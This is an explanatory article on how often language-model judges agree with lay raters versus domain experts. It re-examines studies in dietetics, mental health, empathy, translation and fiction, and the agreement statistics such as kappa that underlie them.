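# When model judges agree with lay raters but not with domain experts

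## Model judges, lay raters and experts: how their agreement is measured

A model judge is a language model prompted to score or compare the answers of other language models. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). People used to do this work. Some were domain experts, meaning professionals trained in the field the answer is about, such as registered dietitians or lawyers. Many more were lay raters, who lack that training and are often paid crowd workers. The two groups do not always favour the same answers, and in some specialised fields, including dietetics and mental health, model judges have agreed with lay raters more often than with experts. This raises the question of whether cheap AI feedback misses the same problems as cheap human feedback. The evidence consists largely of agreement figures, which are easy to misread.

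### What a model judge does

In the most familiar setup, the judge receives a user's question, two answers marked A and B, and an instruction to choose between them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a default prompt with instructions to evaluate the answers impartially and consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a verdict of A, B or a tie, which a program then extracts. Because this single verdict combines all these qualities, it is close to an overall preference.

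Many models favour whichever answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times. When the two answers were deliberately similar, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave the same verdict in both orders in only 65% of cases.

A judge can also score each answer by itself, for instance from 1 to 10. This scales better, since ten chatbots need only ten scores per question but 45 pairwise comparisons. However, scoring is less sensitive to small differences between answers. The two methods can also give different results. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, points out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4 and still not choose the first when it compares them directly.

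The third form uses a rubric, a written list of criteria by which the judge scores an answer. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses seven criteria to assess chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis, including whether the reply stigmatises the user, validates a delusion or gives no referral. The judge assesses each criterion separately, so researchers can see which ones it gets wrong.

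Any of these forms can include a reference answer, which the judge is meant to treat as correct and compare with the candidate answers. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, with the candidate answers shown in both orders. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. When GPT-4 first solved each problem without seeing the candidates, and was then given its own solution as the reference, the failures fell to 3. So a judge can misjudge answers to a problem that it can solve itself.

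The reasons for replacing human raters with model judges are mainly money and time. Zheng and colleagues paid their human raters $20 for 20 questions, about $35 an hour, and described human evaluation as exceptionally slow and costly. In *LLJ Cards*, a guide to documenting evaluations that use model judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) attribute the spread of these judges to flexibility, scale and cost, and to a belief that their verdicts align well with human ones.

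### The MT-Bench claim

MT-Bench was an early and influential source of the belief that a strong model matches human preferences about as well as people match one another's. Zheng and colleagues wrote its 80 two-turn questions to compare chatbots. Six models answered them, and 58 people cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures for the first turn were 66% and 63%.

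The 58 people the paper calls experts were mostly graduate students, from more than ten universities, whom it describes as more skilled than the average crowd worker. The questions included requests for a travel blog post about Hawaii, the value of a polynomial and an explanation of economic indicators. The result is therefore evidence about educated generalists and mostly general questions. It doesn't show how well a model judge would agree with a dietitian about a meal plan for a patient with kidney disease.

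Agreement also depends on how difficult the comparisons are. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were close in quality, and nearly 100% when one was far better. A test set with many lopsided pairs will therefore make almost any judge look reliable.

### How a verdict becomes a habit

Developers use preferences to train chatbots as well as to rank them. In preference training, they adjust a model so that it produces answers raters prefer. Typically, raters first compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that a reward model, unlike a judge that compares pairs, scores each answer independently, and the answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one. Developers then train the chatbot further to produce answers with high scores.

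AI feedback replaces human ratings with a model judge's verdicts, either for evaluation or as a training signal. *FairJudge* (2026) describes model judges as a practical approach to both. A judge's mistake can distort a ranking when its verdicts are used for evaluation, and change how the chatbot behaves when they are used for training. For example, if a judge never penalises an answer about a medicine for leaving out a dangerous interaction, training on its verdicts does not push the chatbot to include the warning. If the judge also rewards brevity or a reassuring tone, training pushes it to leave the warning out.

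Many of the models now used as judges were themselves trained on human preference ratings, and Zheng and colleagues gave this as the reason to expect their verdicts to align with human ones. If those raters could not detect a certain kind of fault, the judge may have learned to overlook it too.

A model judge's score can rise much faster than the knowledge of the model it rates. LLaMA-7B, a small model without chat training, scored 2.74 out of 10 with GPT-4 as judge, and 5.95 after fine-tuning on about 3,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The fine-tuning had mostly taught it a style, which isn't necessarily harmful, since a clear style has some value to users.

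### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges, or two groups of judges, give the same verdict. Its weakness is that some agreement comes free. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two judges would reach if each kept their usual mix of verdicts but assigned them without regard to the answers. Kappa is 0 at that level, 1 when the judges agree perfectly, and below 0 when they agree less often than chance.

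If two judges each prefer answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, by chance they would both choose A on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both choose B on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for a chance agreement of 68%. If they agree on 80% of items, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each chose A half the time instead, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

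Correcting for chance lowers real figures just as much as in the example above. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ran 21 model judges on MT-Bench and found that the agreement rate exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for each judge. An agreement rate of 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, which implies chance agreement of about 69%, close to the value in the example. Chance agreement that high requires one verdict to be far more common than the others. The paper therefore cannot be right to attribute the large gap to a balanced spread of verdicts over A, B and tie, since three equally common verdicts would put chance agreement at 33%.

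Kappa depends on how often each verdict occurs, so a judge's kappa with experts and its kappa with lay raters can differ partly because the two groups give each verdict at different rates. For scores on a scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones. The usual labels for kappa, such as "substantial" for values from 0.61 to 0.80, rely on conventional cut-offs with no evidence behind them. A kappa of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what kappa two competent people would reach on the same items.

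### Why experts are the yardstick

Interpreting a model judge's agreement with experts requires measuring expert–expert agreement, which is how often experts agree with one another. If two dietitians give the same verdict on 75% of answers, a model judge that matches a dietitian on 73% does about as well as a second dietitian would. If the dietitians agree on 95%, then 73% is poor.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared its judge with human annotators in general. The judge agreed with them on 86.7% of items (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used five experts and reported the range of agreement between pairs of them. On one of its three measures, the judge's kappa was 0.77, well inside the experts' range of 0.62 to 0.88. On another, it was 0.82, and the experts' range was 0.82 to 0.91. The paper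 describes both results as comparable to human agreement, which is fair, though the second is only just within the range.

A judge's agreement with lay raters and with experts must be measured the same way before the two can be compared. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first figure counts a match with any expert, so the judge had several chances to be right on each item.

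Comparing a model judge with the experts' average score, but the experts only with each other, makes the experts look worse than they are. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts gave scores from 1 to 5, and the average correlation between two of them was only 0.158. The model judge correlated much better than that with the experts' average score, and the paper presents this as a sign that the judge is closer to expert opinion than the experts are to each other. But an average is easier to match than one person's scores, because individual quirks cancel out in it. If every pair of experts correlated at 0.158, a single expert would correlate with the average of the other fifteen at roughly 0.34, which is a fairer figure to compare the judge with. Nearly all the scores were also close to the top of the scale, which leaves little variation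 for any correlation to measure.

MT-Bench has the same problem to a mild degree, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is two thirds. This difference in how agreement is counted may explain some of GPT-4's lead over human raters, 85% against 81%.

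### Random error and blind spots

Disagreement with experts can come from random error, as when a rater gets tired, misreads a sentence or wavers on a close call. It can also come from a blind spot, a kind of fault that a judge systematically fails to notice or penalise.

Averaging raters' judgements reduces the errors they make independently, but not the errors they share. If each rater has a 30% chance of missing a given fault, independently of the others, a majority of three will miss it about 22% of the time and a majority of eleven about 8%. But if the fault is a drug interaction that none of the raters has heard of, they will all miss it, however many there are.

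Panels of model judges face the same limit if their errors overlap. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with each other on 94% to 96% of non-tied comparisons, but with the human voters on only 83% to 87%. Random error among the voters probably explains part of the gap, so the figures do not show that the models were wrong, but they do suggest that the three models' judgments are far from independent.

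Consistency is a poor guide to correctness. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three model judges and three examiners graded the same 15 answers from Thai bar-exam essays. The mean weighted kappa was 0.71 between models and 0.47 between examiners. Almost all of the difference came from three answers on a point the regulations don't address, and the two panels were about equally consistent on the other twelve. Because the law gave no settled answer on that point, the models' agreement may be due to a shared habit as easily as to insight.

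A judge can also have a good overall score and still miss one kind of fault every time. Suppose an expert rejects 20 of 100 answers. The judge rejects 15 of those 20 but accepts the other five, which all contain a kind of fault it never catches, and it agrees with the expert on the remaining 80. The agreement rate is 95% and kappa is about 0.83, which most papers would report as excellent. Breaking results down by criterion helps reveal such faults. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, the three judges had overall kappas with the human consensus of 0.56 to 0.75, but kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Chehbouni and colleagues argue more broadly that matching a chosen reference is only one part of showing that an evaluation is valid.

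### The alternative annotator test

Most studies report an agreement figure and leave the reader to decide whether it is high enough. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a yes-or-no test of whether a model can replace a human annotator.

At least three people label the same sample, usually 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether the model's label or that person's label better matches the labels of the remaining people. The researcher then calculates the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if its share is significantly larger than the person's share minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects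 for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers and 0.2 when they are experts, because expert time costs more. The model therefore gets more leeway on expert tasks, where the stakes are often highest. A blind spot that affects somewhat less than a fifth of the items could fall within the 0.2 allowance.

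With the right prompting, at least one of the six models passed the test on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the majority verdict most often, on 68% of items, but beat none of the three annotators. This weakens the early claim of parity only slightly, because the sample had 120 items and only about two annotators for each, which gave the test little power to pass any model. Results also varied within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

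The test has a single-expert version for fields where experts are scarce. One expert and several non-experts label the same sample, and the test measures whether the model or a non-expert is closer to the expert. A developer faces nearly the same choice when the budget covers only a few hours of a dietitian's time and crowd workers or a model must do the rest of the labeling. Calderon and colleagues warn that careless or unqualified non-experts make the model look good, and they ask researchers to publish the human labels so that others can check them.

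Even when the non-experts are competent, a model judge can pass by matching the expert more often than they do and still share their blind spot. Suppose an expert judges 100 answers as acceptable or not, the model matches the expert on 70, and a lay rater matches on 60. All 30 of the model's errors may be among the lay rater's 40. The model would then avoid ten of the lay rater's errors but repeat the other 30, and the two would agree on 90 answers. Detecting this requires comparing the model with the expert, the lay rater with the expert, and the model with the lay rater, all on the same answers.

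## The dietetics and mental health study

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had experts, lay raters and a model judge compare the same pairs of answers in dietetics and mental health. In both fields, the judge agreed with the lay raters more often than with the experts. The gap is wide in percentage points, but each field had only 25 prompts, and the evidence is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest.

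### The comparison and its results

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker OpenAI model, each answered 25 prompts on dietetics and 25 on mental health. Ten registered dietitians chose the better answer in each dietetics pair, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for mental health. GPT-4 judged the same pairs using AlpacaEval, an open-source framework in which a model picks the better of two answers. In a follow-up, ten lay raters per field also compared the answers.

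GPT-4 judged the pairs using two prompts. The default prompt asked for "human-preferred answers", a phrase that covers lay people as much as professionals. The other prompt also told GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field.

| Agreement on overall preference | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts, default instruction | 64% | 60% |
| Judge and experts, expert instruction | 68% | 64% |
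| Judge and lay raters, default instruction | 80% | 80% |
| Judge and lay raters, expert instruction | 76% | 76% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

The abstract gives agreement with experts as 68% in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Those figures are for the expert instruction, while the 80% for lay raters is for the default instruction, so they are not directly comparable. The gap between lay raters and experts is 16 points in dietetics and 20 in mental health under the default instruction, and 8 and 12 under the expert instruction. *Evaluation Workflows for Large Language Models (LLMs) that Integrate Domain Expertise* (Szymanski, 2025), the first author's later summary of her doctoral work, reverses the abstract's figures, giving 64% to 68% for nutrition and mental health "respectively".

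### Sixteen prompts against twenty

The paper does not explain how the researchers combined the ratings of ten people, and the strength of the result depends on this. All eight figures for the judge are multiples of 4%, which is what 25 prompts would produce if the researchers first merged each group's ratings into one verdict per prompt. Only a quarter of whole percentages are multiples of 4, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. If they merged the ratings this way, GPT-4 under the default instruction matched the dietitians on 16 prompts and the lay raters on 20, and in mental health it matched the psychologists on 15 and the lay raters on 20.

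The calculations from here on are not in the paper. A standard test of the difference between two proportions, with 25 prompts on each side, gives a z of about 1.3 in dietetics and 1.5 in mental health. Both are below 1.96, the conventional threshold for significance. Pooling the two fields gives a z of about 2.0, just above the threshold.

Szymanski and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001. A test can reach that value if it counts every rating separately, but only for the default instruction. Ten people rating 25 pairs make 250 ratings per group, which raises z to about 4.0 in dietetics and 4.9 in mental health. Under the expert instruction, the dietetics comparison is 68% against 76%, which gives a z of about 2.0 and a p-value just under 0.05.

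Counting each rating separately also wrongly treats the ratings as independent. The ten dietitians rated the same 25 pairs, and the test compares all of them with the same GPT-4 verdicts, so if GPT-4 makes an odd choice on one prompt, most of the ten will disagree with it. Since two dietitians agreed 75% of the time, the group's 250 ratings carry about as much information as 49 independent ones. If the lay group's ratings are similarly correlated, z falls to about 1.8 in dietetics and 2.2 in mental health.

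The gap is suggestive, more so because it runs in the same direction in both fields. A firmer answer would have needed more prompts, since adding raters helps little once ten people have rated each pair. If experts and lay raters differ on about a third of prompts, a study would need roughly 100 prompts per field to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point gap.

### How far the judge falls short of an expert

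GPT-4's agreement with the dietitians was 64%, 11 points below the dietitians' 75% agreement with one another. But 75% is not a multiple of 4%, so it must come from a different count, most likely an average over pairs of individual dietitians. GPT-4 was compared with the group's verdict, which is easier to match than one person's, so it had an easier task than the dietitians.

A fair comparison would use the rate at which one dietitian matches the majority of the other nine. Since pairs of dietitians agreed 75% of the time, that rate should be between 75% and about 85%. It would be near the bottom of the range if the dietitians split evenly on a few prompts and were unanimous on the rest, and near the top if their disagreements were spread evenly over all the prompts. For the psychologists, the range is 72% to 83%. GPT-4 would then be 11 to 21 points below the experts in dietetics and 12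 to 23 points below them in mental health, so the published figures may make it look closer to an expert than it was.

The small number of prompts also limits this comparison. A match on 16 of 25 prompts is consistent with a true agreement rate from about 45% to 80%, and a dietitian might do no better than 80%.

### The prompts on which experts and lay raters differ

Whether GPT-4 shares the lay raters' blind spots depends on how it judged the prompts where experts and lay raters chose different answers. The paper does not report how often the two groups agreed, but its totals limit the possible range.

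In dietetics under the default instruction, GPT-4 differed from the dietitians on 9 prompts and from the lay raters on 5. If every verdict picks one of the two answers, with no ties, GPT-4 must agree with exactly one group wherever the groups disagree, and either match both or differ from both wherever they agree. The groups then differ on 14 prompts if GPT-4 never differed from both at once, and on only 4 if all 5 of its disagreements with the lay raters were also disagreements with the dietitians. In every case, GPT-4 agrees with the lay raters on four more of the disputed prompts than it does with the dietitians.

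| Prompts on which dietitians and lay raters differ | GPT-4 sides with lay raters | GPT-4 sides with dietitians | GPT-4 differs from both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 14 | 9 | 5 | 0 |

In the first row, GPT-4 agrees with the lay raters whenever they disagree with the dietitians. But the lay raters agree with the dietitians on 5 of the 9 prompts where GPT-4 does not, so they would have corrected more than half of its departures. In the last row, the lay raters share all 9 of GPT-4's departures and would have corrected none. Yet GPT-4 agrees with them on only 9 of the 14 prompts where they disagree with the dietitians, which is not far from chance.

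The missing number also determines whether lay raters or GPT-4 are the better cheap substitute for dietitians. If lay raters and dietitians differ on 8 prompts or fewer, they agree on at least 68% of prompts, compared with GPT-4's 64%. If they differ on 10 or more, they agree on at most 60%, and GPT-4 is the better substitute. (The number must be even for the totals to add up.) A difference on 14 prompts would mean that lay raters and dietitians agreed less often than chance, which is hard to believe when both groups were comparing a strong model with a weaker one. The true number is therefore probably towards the lower end, where lay raters do better than GPT-4.

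In mental health, GPT-4 differed from the psychologists on 10 prompts and from the lay raters on 5. The psychologists and lay raters therefore differed from each other on between 5 and 15 prompts, and among these, GPT-4 matched the lay raters on five more prompts than it matched the psychologists.

The proper test here uses only the disputed prompts, because the experts, the lay raters and GPT-4 all judged the same pairs. In dietetics, it can't reach significance whatever the missing number is. Even the most lopsided possible split, 4 to 0, has a p-value of 0.125, the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way. In mental health, the most lopsided possible split is 5 to 0, with a p-value of 0.06. For both fields combined, the p-value could be anywhere from 0.004 (a split of 9 to 0) to 0.14 (19 to 10). Readers would need one more agreement figure for each field to calculate it.

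By the same count, the expert instruction raised GPT-4's agreement with experts by only one prompt in each field and lowered its agreement with lay raters by one. The simplest explanation is that in each field GPT-4 changed its verdict on one prompt where experts and lay raters disagreed, though it may also have changed other verdicts that cancelled out. A model can easily change one verdict in 25 when it runs twice with the same instructions, so the study is weak evidence about whether telling a judge to act as an expert helps.

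### One strong model and one weak one

Every pair consisted of one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo. If most people usually prefer GPT-4o's answers, chance agreement is high. The paper does not report how often each group chose GPT-4o, so a reader cannot calculate kappa.

A judge that picked GPT-4o every time without reading either answer would agree with each group whenever that group preferred GPT-4o. If lay raters preferred it on 20 dietetics prompts and the dietitians on 16, this judge would agree with the lay raters 80% of the time and with the dietitians 64% of the time, exactly as GPT-4 did. GPT-4 surely did read the answers, but the overall figures don't show whether it shared lay people's reactions to particular answers or simply favoured the stronger model more consistently than the experts did.

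A general bias toward GPT-4o could still be a fault. If GPT-4o sometimes gives polished but unsafe advice, a judge that nearly always picks its answers will pass that advice. But this fault would differ from the one the lay comparison seems to reveal, and would need a different remedy. It might also have nothing to do with lay people, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same developer and may share a style.

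### What the experts noticed

The experts and GPT-4 also explained their choices in writing, and these explanations show some of the reasons they disagreed. In some cases, GPT-4 missed harmful advice that the experts objected to. In others, it mistook detail for clarity.

The harmful advice is more serious and more likely to reflect a blind spot, because recognising dangerous advice often takes knowledge that is in neither the question nor the answer. For instance, advice to count calories carefully may look sensible to most readers but alarm a clinician who suspects an eating disorder. Confusing detail with clarity is closer to a difference in standards. A dietitian may want a client to remember two changes to make this week, and a long account of nutrients can make them hard to pick out.

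Neither kind of example establishes a blind spot, which would require counting the answers in which experts found harmful advice and in how many of those GPT-4 missed it. A model's written explanation also may not reflect what produced its verdict. GPT-4 may praise an answer's detail after choosing it for another reason.

The experts and the judge also answered narrower questions about particular aspects of the answers, such as clarity. Agreement varied from one aspect to another, and Szymanski concludes that different fields will need their own evaluation frameworks. That conclusion may be right, but these results are weak evidence for it. The percentages correspond to only 9 to 11 comparisons per aspect, or about 50 in each field, which suggests two such questions per prompt. One changed answer moves a figure by about ten points, and agreement on 6 of 10 comparisons is compatible with a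 true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%. The figure for clarity in dietetics under the expert instruction does not fit these counts and may be an error. It remains unclear whether GPT-4 is worse at judging some qualities than others, or whether the expert instruction helps with some and hurts with others.

### Why a judge might side with lay raters

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 agrees with lay people because its developers tuned it on lay people's preferences. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. The study used one judge, already tuned this way, and did not compare it with a version of the same model that lacked this tuning or was tuned on experts' preferences.

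Other explanations fit the results equally well, including the judge's prompt. GPT-4 was asked which answers humans would prefer, and most humans are not dietitians, so predicting the general public's preferences would be consistent with the prompt. The expert instruction partly tested this explanation, and agreement with experts hardly changed. But that instruction gave GPT-4 a different role without listing what a dietitian looks for.

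Another possibility is that the model did not know the advice was dangerous. A model and a lay rater who both lack that knowledge will accept the same answer, even if the model has never learned from a lay person's rating. GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and knows less than current models, so if ignorance caused its misses, a newer judge with more medical knowledge should make fewer of them. If GPT-4 instead learned from its raters to overlook such faults, more knowledge alone might not help, because a judge could know that the advice is harmful and still rate the answer no lower for it.

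A related study by the same group complicates the idea that models simply absorb lay preferences. According to Szymanski, the researchers asked experts, lay people and models to write criteria for evaluating answers. The experts wrote fact-based criteria with long-term effects in mind, and the lay people cared most about usability and clarity. Unlike either group, the models concentrated on the immediate requirements of the task. A model could still choose between two answers as a lay person would, because writing criteria is a different task. But if GPT-4 did inherit its preferences from lay raters, it did not inherit them completely enough for them to show in the criteria that models write.

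## Other studies that put experts, lay people and models side by side

The dietetics and mental health study does not report how often its experts and lay raters agreed with each other, so we can't tell from it whether the judge missed the same things as the lay raters. A study of empathy in text conversations reports all three comparisons on the same items, but there the model judge was much closer to the experts than to the crowd. Studies of other kinds of text have mixed results, though several used different texts for different groups or included no model judge.

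### Rating empathy

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another tries to offer support. The conversations come from four datasets, each with its own set of questions about the supporter's replies, such as how far the supporter encouraged the other person to say more or gave unsolicited advice. Three experts in empathic communication, a varying number of crowd workers and three models answered the questions, 21 in all, on scales of three to seven points.

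The three models gave similar ratings, and the main analysis uses only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), with a few examples in the prompt. The table shows median weighted kappas. The medians for single frameworks and for the crowd with Gemini are calculated from the paper's kappas for each question.

| Framework (number of questions) | Experts with one another | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowd | Crowd and Gemini |
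|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues (3) | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| EPITOME (3) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Perceived Empathy (9) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Lend an Ear (6) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| All (21) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Gemini agreed more with the experts than with the crowd on 20 of the 21 questions. The exception was fluency, where both kappas were low.

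Careless crowd workers could produce part of this gap, because random answers match other ratings only by chance. If a third of the crowd's ratings were random, its kappa with the experts and its kappa with Gemini would both fall by about a third, so carelessness can't explain which of the two is larger. Over all 21 questions, the crowd agreed less with Gemini (0.30) than with the experts (0.33), the opposite of what we would expect if Gemini rated the way the crowd does. The crowd did agree more with Gemini than with the experts on the Lend an Ear conversations, but Gemini's ratings there were still far closer to the experts' than to the crowd's.

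The claim that Gemini matches experts as well as they match one another is weaker. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is easier to match than one expert's ratings, but they compared the experts only with each other individually. They also compared the crowd with the median, so this doesn't affect the gap between Gemini and the crowd.

The overall medians also depend heavily on one framework, Perceived Empathy. It supplies nine of the 21 questions, including whether the other person would feel understood, validated, accepted or seen. The experts' answers to most of them overlapped so much that the nine are close to a single measurement. The crowd also did worst on this framework. But on Empathetic Dialogues, the crowd came closer to the experts than Gemini did. On whether the replies were relevant, the crowd's kappa with the experts was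 0.56 and Gemini's was 0.23.

Crowd workers' average rating was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. Weighted kappa falls when one group rates consistently higher than the other, even if both rank the conversations in the same order. Kumar and colleagues suggest that untrained raters give the supporter credit for good intentions, while experts rate what the supporter wrote. In one conversation the supporter replied, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The crowd worker gave this the highest score, but the experts all called it a weak attempt to explore the person's situation, since it passes the job of helping to someone else.

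The crowd was also unreliable on replies that dismiss a person's feelings. In 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. Gemini also did badly on the question about dismissing emotions, where its kappa with the experts was only 0.17, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts. This question is probably the closest to harm of the 21, and it had Gemini's lowest kappa with the experts. Gemini's kappa with the crowd was even lower, at 0.10, so it was not simply repeating the crowd's readings. The kappa alone doesn't show whether Gemini missed dismissive replies or saw them where the experts did not.

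Averaging the crowd's ratings still left its agreement with experts below expert–expert agreement, as would happen if crowd workers shared the same generous standard. The EPITOME raters had an hour of training and still fell short of expert level, which Kumar and colleagues treat as evidence that training does not close the gap. Training may have narrowed the gap, though, since these raters' median kappa with the experts was 0.51, the highest of the four crowds, even though only one of them rated each conversation. The conversations and questions also differed between datasets, so training is only one possible reason for the higher agreement.

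Experts are less obviously the right standard for empathy than for dietetics. In the Perceived Empathy data, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies they received. The crowd agreed with those ratings more closely than the experts did on six of the nine questions, with median kappas of 0.33 and 0.11 respectively. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people who received the replies may both have rated too kindly, which would make their ratings similar without any shared insight. Still, a reply meant to make someone feel understood has partly succeeded if that person does, whereas a client can be satisfied with a meal plan that is unsafe.

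The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, where Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) again conclude that the models approach the reliability of experts and exceed that of crowd workers.

### Expert and lay ratings in JUDGE-BENCH

The broadest evidence that models agree more with lay raters comes from JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had already rated. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had 11 models rate the same items, usually with the instructions the human raters had received. For ratings on a scale, every model's scores correlated more strongly with those of non-experts than with those of experts.

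In the paper's results for separate datasets, GPT-4o's correlation with human raters averaged about 0.65 on three datasets scored by lay raters and about 0.45 on ten scored by experts. This gives only a rough size for the gap, because the two groups did different work. The lay raters judged whether a line was a plausible next turn in a conversation, or scored summaries of news articles. The experts scored translations, chatbot replies and chains of reasoning. GPT-4o's correlations with experts ranged from 0.17 on one set of translations to 0.82 on solutions to school maths problems, higher than any of its correlations with lay raters. The type of task therefore makes more difference than the 0.20 between the two averages.

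Some tasks also allow higher agreement than others. For several datasets, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated a ceiling, the correlation between a single human rater and the combined ratings of the group. GPT-4o reached 83% to 95% of that ceiling on the lay datasets. It did nearly as well on the two sets of professional translation ratings that had a ceiling estimate, reaching 78% and 87%. It reached only 36% and 46% on two sets of chatbot replies, which contain just 60 items each. Much of the apparent effect of expertise may come from a few tasks on which GPT-4o did poorly.

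The direction reverses when raters choose a category, such as "safe" or "unsafe", instead of giving a score. The paper reports the split between experts and non-experts only for scores, but the same rough calculation for categories gives GPT-4o an average kappa of about 0.33 on 14 expert datasets and 0.09 on three lay ones. This is also weak evidence that models side with experts, because two of the three lay datasets concern the safety of chatbot replies, where the models did badly whoever rated them.

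One of those safety datasets contains the only direct comparison in the collection. Experts and crowd workers rated the same 350 conversations, and GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowd. None of the other main models showed a clear gap either. Nearly all the kappas were at or below chance, so the result is weak evidence about which group the models resemble.

Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that the gap they found may arise because non-experts rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. They also point out that people and models can agree because they share the same biases, in which case a high correlation would be a warning sign.

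### Translation

Crowd workers and professionals have both long evaluated machine translation, and JUDGE-BENCH includes four sets of professional ratings. For two of these sets, professional translators later re-rated the entries to a 2020 news translation contest on a scale of 0 to 6. The other two come from the 2023 edition of a similar contest, whose organisers had switched from crowd workers to professional or semi-professional raters.

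GPT-4o's correlation with professional translators was 0.63 for English to German and 0.54 for Chinese to English in the 2020 data, but only 0.22 and 0.17 in the 2023 data. Other models' correlations fell in the same way, so the drop probably has less to do with GPT-4o than with the translations or the rating method. The 2023 raters used a scale of 0 to 100, and as the competing systems improve, their translations differ less in quality. Bavaresco and colleagues did not compare the models with crowd ratings of the same translations, so their figures don't show whether the models agree more closely with crowd workers than with professionals.

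### Literary prose

Trained and untrained readers of fiction often prefer different texts, so fiction is a good place to test which group a model judge agrees with. Much of this research has no model judge, but *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes one. In that study, 26 professional writers read short passages closely and marked expressions that were novel and expressions that were "non-pragmatic", meaning they did not make sense or sounded odd in context. One such expression, in a passage by GPT-5, was a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs".

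The researchers then asked models to find the same expressions. They scored the results on F1, a measure that runs to 100 and combines how many of the writers' expressions a model found with how many of its own picks were right. GPT-5, with examples in its prompt, scored 41.3 for novel expressions and 13.5 for non-pragmatic ones, compared with 9.6 and 2.3 for random picks. Most of the expressions GPT-5 flagged as non-pragmatic were not ones the writers had flagged.

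In a second step, GPT-5 counted both kinds of expression in pairs of passages for which people had already chosen a favourite. A higher count of novel expressions predicted the preferences of three expert writers (p = 0.014) and, less certainly, those of the crowd (p = 0.054). A higher count of non-pragmatic expressions predicted rejection by the crowd (p = 0.020) but did not predict the experts' choices (p = 0.83). Saakyan and colleagues suggest that experts and the crowd may differ in how they identify non-pragmatic writing. On this reading, the expressions GPT-5 counts as non-pragmatic are closer to those that bother ordinary readers than to those that bother expert writers.

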